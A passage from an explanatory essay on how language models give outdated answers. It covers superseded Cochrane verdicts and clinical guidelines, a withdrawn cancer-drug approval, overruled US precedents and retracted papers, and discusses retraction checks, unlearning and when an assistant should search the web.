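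Verdicts changed in this way for 512 questions, which make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA. The annotators checked all of these by hand. Vladika and colleagues then asked eight models these questions without giving them anything to read, and the models chose the outdated verdict in 32 to 41% of their answers. The table also shows F1 scores out of 100, which fall both when a model misses a verdict and when it gives that verdict wrongly.

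| Model | Outdated verdict given | F1, all questions | F1, changed questions (latest verdict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 42.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 45.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 38.7 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 43.8 | 32.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 40.9 | 35.3 |

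The percentages in the first column are hard to interpret, because a model that picked verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time. A model that always gave the same answer could also produce similar figures. Always answering "not enough information" would match the outdated verdict for 46% of the questions and the latest one for 31%. Always answering "supported" would match the outdated verdict for 30% and the latest one for 43%, which would make the model look more up to date even if it had no information from the newer reviews.

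The other evidence is better. All eight models scored 3 to 13 points lower on the changed questions than on the full set, although the changed questions may also be harder. Vladika and colleagues also read many of the models' explanations and found that outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. The models often cited reviews that were about ten years old.

A later cutoff wouldn't have prevented most of these errors. The models' training data extended into 2023, and most of the latest verdicts were older than that, so the answers were already out of date when training ended. In OLMo 2's public training data, the titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones. As with old web pages about solved mathematics problems, the superseded version has had more time to spread.

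### How often a verdict changes

To get a base rate from these data, one has to decide which questions to count. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and another 12,122 only once. The share of verdicts that changed is therefore either

$$\frac{512}{1{,}535} \approx 33\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{512}{1{,}535 + 12{,}122} \approx 3.7\%.$$

The higher figure is too high for medical questions in general because reviewers are more likely to update a review when new trials have appeared, and those are the reviews whose verdicts are most likely to change. The lower figure is too low because it counts every question with a single review as unchanged, although nobody had rechecked those questions. Some of those reviews were too recent in January 2024 to have been updated.

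If these changes happened over about eight years, the time between the two antibiotics reviews, the constant-rate formula gives an overturning rate of 0.005 to 0.05 per year, or a 0.5 to 5% chance of a changed verdict over the default gap of 13 months. This range is below the rate of 0.09 to 0.15 derived from Shojania and colleagues' signals for an update, as expected, because some of those signals were only new caveats. A rate of about 0.02 is a reasonable guess for a review's overall verdict, but the range is wide and the eight years are an assumption.

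The totals for each verdict also show how the 512 verdicts changed:

| Change | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to a definite verdict | 237 | 46% |
| From a definite verdict to "not enough information" | 160 | 31% |
| Between "supported" and "refuted" | 115 | 22% |

A model should take special care when it says that evidence is insufficient, because the most common change was from that conclusion to a definite answer. A patient who hears that nobody knows whether a treatment works may turn down one that later trials supported, or stay on one that later trials did not support.

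Claims of insufficient evidence don't seem much more likely to change than definite ones, though. "Not enough information" was the verdict in 42% of all the reviews, so it would account for a large share of the changes even if all verdicts were equally likely to change. If the reviews that Cochrane later updated had the same mix of verdicts, claims of insufficient evidence were only about 1.2 times as likely to change as definite ones. A model that flagged only these claims would also have missed 275 of the 512 changes.

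### What models know about successive guidelines

Doctors often rely on clinical guidelines, which are a professional body's recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic in different years. They used one language model to extract differences between the versions and another to reject pairs that didn't address exactly the same decision. The 721 remaining differences became the questions in TempoMed-Bench. Each question describes a patient or clinical situation, names a guideline and its year, and offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

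In one question, a Korean woman has a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, because her index is below 25, but she has clinical obesity under the society's 2024 guideline, in which her waist measurement can confirm excess fat.

GPT-5 chose the newer recommendation 71% of the time, the older one 15%, and one of the two wrong answers 3%. GPT-4.1 did about equally well, and the other twelve models chose the newer recommendation 45 to 60% of the time. GPT-5 chose the older recommendation five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, which is clearer evidence of outdated knowledge than the MedChangeQA percentages. However, a real recommendation from a few years ago may also sound more plausible than an invented one.

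Accuracy fell gradually with the year of the newer guideline, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data, which would explain the decline before the cutoff but not how a model correctly answers questions about guidelines published afterwards. One likely reason is that guidelines follow trials that may have been public for years, so a model with good medical knowledge can sometimes recognise the newer recommendation among the options.

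Predicting a new guideline seems to be harder without options to choose from. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a 2026 study, had models predict an update to a lymphoma guideline before its publication. They were 37 to 40% accurate, even though the trial data were already public. Because the decline is gradual, a guideline from shortly before the cutoff deserves some of the same caution as one that may have appeared since.

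Guan and colleagues also changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been for the newer guidelines. They suggest that training may cause models to forget older guidance. The models may also have ignored the year and chosen whichever answer seemed best today.

In another test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and its answers followed no regular pattern in 78%. The percentages suggest a sample of only 55 pairs, and a few errors among the 54 answers for each pair may have been enough to make a pattern look irregular. Even so, the results cast doubt on fixing a stale answer by adding a date, because a model can't reliably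 write "As of 2022, the guideline recommended this" unless it knows which version it is recalling.

Search tools helped less than one might expect. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, and to Biomni, a biomedical research agent.

| Model and tools | Correct, newer guidelines | Correct, older guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
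| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The changes range from −3 to +14 points. With 721 questions, a change of one or two points could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 had the three largest gains. Two of them, including the 14-point gain, were for older guidelines, which matter less to a patient who wants to know what doctors recommend now.

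Guan and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to conflicts between retrieved documents. Their example is a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract, for which a web search returned the right guideline along with others. But in the log they print, the entry for the right guideline contains only its abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up, so the model may never have received the recommendation.

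### A cancer drug that lost an approval

Sacituzumab govitecan (sold by Gilead as Trodelvy) is a cancer drug that combines an antibody with a chemotherapy agent. In April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration gave it accelerated approval for people with advanced urothelial cancer, the most common kind of bladder cancer, who had already received two other types of treatment. The evidence was a trial with 112 patients and no comparison group. The FDA (2021) reported that tumours shrank or disappeared in 27.7% of patients (95% confidence interval 19.6 to 36.9%) and said that continued approval might depend on a confirmatory trial.

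On May 30, 2024, Gilead (2024) announced that patients in the confirmatory trial had not lived significantly longer on the drug than on standard chemotherapy. *Overcoming resistance in advanced urothelial carcinoma*, a review of such treatments, reports that the drug shrank tumours in 23% of patients, compared with 14% for chemotherapy, but that more patients on the drug died with dangerously low white blood cell counts. On October 18, Gilead (2024) announced plans to give up the approval for this cancer, and the FDA completed the withdrawal on November 22.

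The European Association of Urology's guideline changed too. The 2024 edition recommended considering the drug and cited a response rate of 27%, but the 2025 edition dropped the recommendation, according to *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026). EMJ's *Updated EAU Guidelines Transform Bladder Cancer Management* reports that the 2025 edition also added a recommendation for another drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for some patients. A model that had learned only the 2024 edition could therefore suggest a treatment the guideline no longer recommends and omit one it now does.

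Only some of the claims about sacituzumab govitecan went out of date:

| Claim in text from early 2024 | Status after the 2025 guideline |
|---|---|
| "Tumours responded in 27.7% of patients in the first trial" | Still true of that trial |
| "The FDA has approved it for advanced urothelial cancer" | False since November 22, 2024 |
| "The European guideline recommends considering it" | False since the 2025 edition |
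| "The FDA has approved it for breast cancer" | Unaffected by the withdrawal |

A model could mislead a patient with bladder cancer by quoting an accurate response rate for a drug. It could also make the opposite mistake and tell a patient with breast cancer that the FDA had withdrawn the drug.

Huang and colleagues use this case to illustrate a possible error, but models have made similar errors in tests. In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, Zhai, Bar and colleagues (2025) gave five AI systems 50 scenarios about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Three specialists judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. Four of the five systems recommended belantamab mafodotin at least once, although its maker had withdrawn it from the market. Two also suggested melflufen, another withdrawn drug.

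The fifth system, HopeAI, received the best ratings, but some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. The paper also dates all the answers to June 2024, three months before the release date it gives for one of the models. The paper is therefore better evidence of the kind of error models make than of how often current models make it. The FDA approved belantamab mafodotin again in October 2025, in combination with two other drugs, so the information that it was withdrawn is now outdated too.

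### Signs that a finding is provisional

Sacituzumab govitecan received accelerated approval for bladder cancer based on a single small trial. Both facts were signs that the approval might not last, and a model can look for similar signs in the text it recalls or reads.

| Sign | Why the finding may change | What to look for later |
|---|---|---|
| Interim analysis | Researchers analysed the data before the trial ended | The final analysis |
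| Preprint | Other scientists haven't reviewed it yet | The published version, or a withdrawal |
| Single small study | Chance has a large effect, and there may be no comparison group | A larger randomised trial |
| Accelerated approval | It relies on an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage | The confirmatory trial and the regulator's decision |
| "More studies are needed" | The reviewers couldn't reach a verdict | An updated review |

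A model can use these signs to identify which later result could confirm or overturn a finding, but they don't mean the finding is wrong. In 2023, for instance, a model could have known that sacituzumab govitecan's approval for bladder cancer depended on another trial, but not that the trial would fail.

Papers often omit the warning that a drug's approval is provisional. *Antibody-drug conjugates combinations in cancer treatment*, a review from June 2024, describes the drug as FDA-approved for breast and urothelial cancer. That was still correct, but the sentence doesn't mention that the urothelial approval was accelerated, and the confirmatory trial had already failed by then. A model that relies on that sentence alone will miss this, so it should also try to recall what kind of approval the drug had and which trials supported it.

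### Overruled precedents

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts generally have to follow earlier decisions, known as precedents. A court overrules a precedent when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. Overruling doesn't change the text of the old decision, or of the many later decisions, articles and textbooks that relied on it.

The US Supreme Court seldom overrules its precedents. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 236 pairs, each matching a decision with the precedent or precedents it explicitly overruled. Of these, 154 date from 1954 to 2025, or about two a year. The court has decided more than 20,000 cases, so the average precedent has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being overruled in a given year. The list leaves out precedents that lost force because legislators changed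 the law or a later court narrowed them.

The average is misleading for the precedents people are most likely to ask about. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Lawyers relied on that rule for 40 years. The court heard arguments about whether to overrule *Chevron* in January 2024 and overruled it on June 28. A model with a March 2024 cutoff should have treated the question of *Chevron*'s survival as pending, like *Moody v. NetChoice*, because the precedent's age was little evidence of whether it would survive.

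Zhang and colleagues tested whether five models could recognise an overruling when given the full text of the overruling decision, which had a median length of about 17,600 words. They asked the models three questions. The table shows how often the two best models were right.

| Question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Which case or cases did this decision overrule? | 71% | 73% |
| Did this decision overrule the earlier case? (always yes) | 75% | 42% |
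| Did the earlier case overrule this decision? (always no) | 100% | 100% |

On the second question, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs, and Gemini answered "unknown" for 131. Both models got every answer to the third question right, but answering it required only the rule that an earlier case can't overrule a later one. GPT-5 did much better on the first question for decisions since 1954 (82%) than for those before 1882 (35%), though only 17 decisions were from before 1882.

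This test suggests that giving a model the right document may not be enough, at least for models from 2025 and documents of this length. It tests reading, so it doesn't show what models remember about overruled cases.

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked four models to say from memory in what year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 of its cases. GPT-4 was wrong 73 to 81% of the time, depending on whether the prompt included examples, and the other three models were wrong at least 86% of the time. GPT-4's confidence in these answers was also far higher than its accuracy.

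The researchers then asked the same question about 1,000 cases that the court had never overruled. GPT-4 gave a year for 53%, and Google's PaLM 2 gave one for all of them. These answers were fabricated rather than outdated, and could lead someone to abandon a precedent that still holds. Llama 2 gave a year for only 3%, but it tended to reject the premise of questions in general, and in a similar test it often denied that real cases existed.

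All four models are now several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test was also indirect, because a model may correctly identify a case as overruled and still get the year wrong. Every question included the fact that the case had been overruled, a hint that people asking for legal advice usually don't give. A more realistic test would be to ask models about the law on a topic, without naming any cases, and count the overruled precedents in their answers.

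## Retracted papers that models go on using

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper, usually because of errors, misconduct or a breach of publishing rules. Readers get only a notice that they shouldn't rely on the paper, without the new conclusion that an updated Cochrane review would give them.

A retraction notice is often a separate, short document. In December 2023, for example, the publisher Hindawi retracted a paper on detecting cancer in CT scans. The notice, *Retracted* (2023), has its own DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. It repeats the paper's title but doesn't mention the findings, so text about the findings and text about the retraction share little except that title.

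### How the notice and the claim come apart

By the time a journal retracts a paper, its finding may be in abstract databases, news stories, copies on the researchers' own websites and dozens of later papers. These texts usually stay uncorrected and can end up in training data, where the retraction notice may appear once or not at all. Publishers also mark questioned papers inconsistently. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) lists "correction", "erratum", "expression of concern" and "retracted" as labels they apply for many different reasons.

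Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, the scientific part of the training data for the OLMo models, and found about 12,200, or roughly one in three. In health and biology, the share was nearly half. In a checked sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection, although all the retractions dated from before December 2022. These figures are approximate because an AI model assessed the matches without human review.

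Human authors add to the problem by continuing to cite papers after they are retracted, though usually less often than before. In Gracia's random sample of papers retracted at least two years earlier, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The typical paper had one such citation, but a single paper had 637.

*Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2007 paper on cancer research that its journal retracted for plagiarism within ten months. Other papers cited it more than a hundred times after the retraction. The researchers could read eleven of the citing papers from 2015 and 2016, and all eleven were positive about it. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists unclear marking, hard-to-find notices and poor database indexing among the reasons for such citations. A model trained on the later papers is exposed to the finding again,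 presented approvingly and with no warning that it was retracted.

Wikipedia editors are also slow to correct citations of retracted papers. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, examined 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.7 years. Corrections took longer for papers with many academic citations, whose findings a model is also likely to have read most often.

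### Models that don't know about the retraction

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the title and abstract of each of 161 papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. All the papers had received a lot of attention online, which gave the best chance that the models' training data covered the retractions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b identified 29 papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). In all other cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted.

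All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when independent guesses at their rates would have agreed on fewer than one. So the correct answers weren't lucky guesses, and some information about retractions does reach the weights. When the models denied a retraction, they often gave the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention one, which suggests they had only checked the text in the prompt.

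A later training cutoff would probably not have helped much. All three models have stated cutoffs of mid-2024 or later, though Pęzik and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's knowledge seems to end around September 2023. That model may have missed the latest retractions in the set, but others were more than ten years old.

A model also can't make up for a missing notice by judging the paper itself. Thelwall gave the same models the full text of ordinary published papers and asked whether their methods contained clear errors. gpt-oss-120b answered yes for 58 to 95% of the papers, depending on the journal, and Gemma 3 for at least 97%. Criticism from a model that finds clear errors in almost every paper is of very little use for identifying which ones a journal has withdrawn.

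### How far to believe a model that calls a paper retracted

Models can also say that a sound paper has been retracted, which is a needless and damaging warning. Thelwall tested the three models on 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. They made 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given only the title and abstract. Many answers were missing or unusable, so the 28 false claims are out of about 48,800 usable answers, or 0.057%.

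That seems low enough to trust a model when it does report a retraction, but retractions are rare too. Let $p$ be the share of papers that journals have retracted, $h$ the hit rate (how often the model recognises a retracted paper) and $f$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is right when it calls a paper retracted is

$$P(\text{retracted} \mid \text{model says so}) = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

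*Retractions of publications in radiomics* gives an average of 7.4 retractions per 10,000 radiology papers, or 740 per million. At the three models' combined hit rate of 15%, a model checking a million such papers would correctly flag 112 as retracted and wrongly flag 573 sound ones. Only 16% of the 685 papers it flagged would have been retracted.

In a different test, chatbots caught more of the retracted papers but wrongly flagged many more sound ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list had 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on record, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots recognised fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly called almost 18% of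 Boldt's sound papers retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes, so they seem to have relied partly on his reputation.

The share of retracted papers also varies a lot. *Analyzing retraction trends in urology* found 292 retractions among 679,874 papers, or 0.043%. The journal *Oncotarget* reports a rate of 0.9% for its own papers from 2015 to 2017, including retractions still in preparation. The table shows the chance that a report of a retraction is correct in each case. For the chatbots, I assume a hit rate of 50%, which is slightly generous, and use the false-alarm rate for the other authors.

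| Source of the paper | Share retracted | Open models (15% hits, 0.057% false alarms) | Chatbots (50% hits, 4.5% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urology | 0.043% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Radiology | 0.074% | 16% | 0.8% |
| *Oncotarget*, 2015–2017 | 0.9% | 71% | 9% |

The figures for the open models are probably too high, because their hit rate comes from famous retractions and their false-alarm rate from ordinary papers. An obscure retraction is less likely to appear in a model's training data, and Boldt's case suggests that a model may be more likely to call a sound paper retracted if its author is controversial. But people who ask whether a journal has retracted a paper often have a reason to suspect it, which raises the share of retracted papers among those they ask about. Half of Boldt's 100 papers on the list were retracted, so a chatbot that called one of them retracted was right up to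 74% of the time, even with a false-alarm rate of 18%.

An answer that a paper has not been retracted is even weaker evidence. When an open model gives that answer about a radiology paper, the probability that the paper has been retracted falls only from 0.074% to 0.063%. If the probability started at 50%, it would fall to 46%.

A model that recalls a retraction should therefore treat the memory as a reason to look the paper up. In the radiology example, the memory raises the chance of a retraction from about 1 in 1,350 to 1 in 6, so a quick check is worthwhile, and the model shouldn't state the retraction as fact without one. Nor should the model warn that any paper it cites may have been retracted, since in radiology that warning would be needless more than 99.9% of the time.

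### Models that leave out the warning

A model may know about a retraction and still not mention it. This is harder to test, because silence looks the same as ignorance.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked GPT-4o mini to grade the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had drawn other serious concerns. It graded each paper 30 times from the title and abstract. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 means "internationally excellent", 73% of the papers had an average grade above 3. For all but eight of the papers, the first serious concerns came before the model's training cutoff.

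Nobody asked GPT-4o mini whether it knew of the retractions, but ignorance seems the more likely explanation, since three other models mostly denied the retractions when Thelwall asked them. A mistake by the researchers also suggests this. They submitted two papers whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices, and GPT-4o mini apparently took the notices into account, giving the papers average grades of 1.01 and 1.13.

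Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models to identify the study behind each of 93 conclusions from retracted stem-cell papers. Naming a retracted paper was correct if the model added a warning. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of those answers. Grok 3 did so 69 times and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek-V3 did so only once, but it invented references in 82 of its answers. Counting only citations of retracted papers would make it look like the safest of the three.

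The study doesn't show whether ChatGPT-4o could have identified the retractions if asked about the 28 or so papers it named without a warning. A tester could find out by opening a new conversation for each paper and asking about its retraction. If the model can identify them, a developer needs only to instruct or train it to mention retractions. Otherwise, the developer needs to give it a source to check.

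Other tests used questions closer to what people ask. According to MIT Technology Review, Weikuan Gu's team studied 21 retracted papers on medical imaging and found that ChatGPT's answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), by Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, gives a much worse result for the same study, saying that ChatGPT used retracted studies without a warning in more than 70% of prompts.

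Labenbacher and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The first two questions asked for an overview and for relevant articles on the paper's topic, without naming the paper. The other three asked for a summary of the paper, whether it was retracted, and why. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool handled correctly on all five questions, and how many it brought up without a warning when asked only about the topic.

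| Tool | All five answers correct | Cited without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that they rely on their own databases of papers, which may not keep up with retractions. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. With 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. The results date from summer 2025. The "without a warning" column is hard to compare across tools, because a tool that cites few papers will cite few retracted ones.

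### Findings without a source

A retracted finding is hardest to catch when a model repeats it as general knowledge. Without a cited paper, software has no reference to check and the reader has no page to visit where a retraction notice might appear.

Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", were true. They asked about each claim ten times, without mentioning the paper. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, because those retractions don't cast doubt on the finding. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in 66% of its answers, and false in 1%.

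GPT-4o mini affirmed 12 of the claims all ten times it was asked. It also affirmed at least once that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species was a forgery and the journal had retracted the paper in 2012. The model did better on controversial health topics. Three of the five claims it doubted every time were about COVID-19.

Some of the claims may be true for reasons unrelated to the retracted paper, so the 66% is not an error rate. The study also didn't compare them with claims from sound papers. If GPT-4o mini would have affirmed 66% of those too, the retractions had no effect on its answers, but if it would have affirmed 90%, the retractions or other contrary evidence had some effect. Adding this comparison would take little work and make the result much easier to interpret.

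### Checking, labelling and unlearning

The most practical remedy is to check citations against a list of retractions when the model answers. Software can compare the DOIs or titles of papers cited in a draft with the Retraction Watch database, which contained 52,900 publications in October 2024 according to *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*. If a paper is on the list, the model can add a warning or drop the citation. This also works for papers that journals retracted after the training cutoff.

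There is some evidence that adding retraction data to research tools makes them cite fewer retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four tools questions based on Gu's 21 retracted imaging papers. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. The company behind Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited five.

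OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample as retracted. The five it missed show that the lists or the matching have gaps. A copy of a paper on a personal website may have no DOI to match. The sample came from the Retraction Watch database, so it can't reveal retractions that both lists miss. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling the database comprehensive because people have to compile it by hand.

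A model also needs a citation to check against a list of retracted papers. If it recalls a claim from memory, it needs to search for the studies behind the claim and then check the papers it finds. DeepSeek-V3's invented references show why it shouldn't rely on memory to find those studies either.

Developers could also clean the training data. Removing the papers on the Retraction Watch list is simple, but it leaves the news stories, Wikipedia articles and later papers that repeat the findings. It could also leave the model unable to warn a user who brings up a retracted paper. Gracia proposes labeling each document with a reference to its retraction notice, so that developers can choose whether to drop, replace or flag it. Flagging a paper seems better than dropping it, because the model can then learn about the finding and the retraction together.

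The best evidence for labels comes from a test that put legal texts in the prompt. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union laws, one passage with an error and the other with its official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each passage had its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. However, the labels nearly stated the answer, and Gracia did not test labels in training data.

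A third approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it stops giving particular answers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried this on 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. They wrote several questions about each claim and divided the questions into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set and tested it on both. If it had forgotten the claim itself, it should have failed both.

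The table shows two of the results, with accuracy before and after unlearning. The last column is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimisation | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

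OLMo mostly stopped answering the questions used for unlearning but still got most of the other questions right. Unlearning removed the claims much more thoroughly from Llama, but Llama's general knowledge fell by 14 points, a large loss for removing 141 claims. In another run, OLMo also forgot answers to the other questions, and its accuracy on findings from related papers fell by 19 points.

Even if unlearning worked perfectly, it would be the wrong choice for most assistants. A patient may ask about a treatment because of a retracted paper, and a model that has unlearned the paper can't explain that it was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues argue that general-purpose tools should tell users about a retraction instead of leaving the paper out. They favour checking for retractions after the model has drafted its answer, since developers can do this without changing the model. The same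 argument applies to AI systems that plan research. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Dead Science Walking* that such a system can't give retracted evidence less weight if nothing it reads mentions the retraction.

### What to tell the reader

A retraction removes a paper's support for a finding, but it doesn't prove the finding false. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or manipulated peer review for 22%, problems with images for 17%, plagiarism for 11%, duplicate publication for 10%, and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Thelwall and colleagues note that plagiarism, duplication and ethical violations don't invalidate a finding, whereas mistakes and fraud leave it without reliable evidence.

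In its notice about the CT paper, for instance, Hindawi says only that somebody had compromised the peer review. The publisher can't vouch for the paper, but it doesn't identify an error in the results. The 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet is one of the 15 papers that Labenbacher and colleagues used. Its authors retracted it in 2018 because of problems with how they had assigned people to diets, and at the same time published a new analysis with a similar estimate of the benefit. A model would be wrong to tell a reader that the retraction had disproved the diet's benefits.

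An answer should treat the retraction and the truth of the finding as separate matters. A model could write, "A 2019 paper reported that this extract reduces weight, but the journal retracted it in 2022 because the data were unreliable. I found no other study that supports the claim." If the journal retracted the paper as a duplicate, the model should cite the original publication. It should call the finding false only if other evidence shows that it is, as with the forged cheetah fossil.

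A model should take the reason for a retraction from the official notice, because models often get it wrong from memory. Gemma 3 correctly identified a retracted paper on superconductors but gave data fabrication as one of the reasons. The passages Thelwall quotes from the notice mention an inaccurate account of the materials and methods, and concerns about the reliability of some data, but not fabrication. In another case, a model invented an entire notice retracting a sound mathematics paper for plagiarism. If a model recalls a retraction and can't look it up, it should say that it hasn't confirmed the retraction, leave out the reason, and direct the reader to the paper's page on the journal's website.

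## Deciding when to check, and what to do with newer information

A model that searched the web before every answer would miss fewer retractions and revised findings. But *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) explains that chatbots don't search for every question because live search uses a lot of computing resources and makes people wait. A model or its developer therefore has to decide which questions are worth a search.

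### A rule for searching

Let $P$ be the chance that a claim has been overturned, $H$ the harm of a stale answer, $s$ the chance that a search would correct it, and $C$ the cost of the search, including the reader's wait. A search is worthwhile if

$$P \times H \times s > C.$$

The table applies this to two of the example claims over the default 13-month gap. The harms, the search cost and the values of $s$ are illustrative assumptions.

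| | "P versus NP is unsolved" | "A review found too little evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A curious student | A patient choosing a treatment |
| Chance of being overturned, $P$ | 5% | 2% |
| Harm of a stale answer, $H$ | $1 | $1,000 |
| Chance that a search corrects it, $s$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected benefit, $P \times H \times s$ | 5 cents | About $10 |
| Cost of a search, $C$ | 5 cents | 5 cents |

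For the student, it hardly matters whether the model searches. The 5% comes from an assumed overturning rate of 0.05 per year, which is low because P versus NP is much harder than most catalogued problems. At 0.2 per year, the low end of the range for those problems, the benefit of searching would be about 18 cents, and the model should search.

The patient's claim is less likely to have been overturned, but a search is worth about 200 times its cost because a mistake could do great harm. Even if the harm were only $10, the search would be worth twice its cost. $s$ is lower because the right medical source is difficult to find and read, and search tools improved the models' answers only slightly, if at all, in most of the TempoMed-Bench tests. For the date of the Battle of Hastings, $P$ is so close to zero that no realistic harm would justify a search.

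### What developers tell their assistants

In April 2026, Anthropic seems to have added a "search first" section to the instructions for Claude's chat apps. The text comes from *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, a comparison of leaked instructions for two versions of Claude. The section requires Claude to search before it answers any factual question about the present-day world, such as who holds a role, what something costs or whether a law still applies. Claude should not answer from memory first and then offer to check, and its confidence "is not an excuse to skip search."

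The Opus 4.7 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) has no such section, but Anthropic doesn't publish everything Claude reads. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the model answered that separate blocks cover web search and other features. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the same passage appears in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, so it is probably genuine.

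Under the instruction, the model decides whether to search based on the category of question rather than the estimates in the formula. This works well for prices and office-holders, which change often enough that a search is nearly always worthwhile. It also avoids relying on the model's confidence, which doesn't fall when a fact changes after training.

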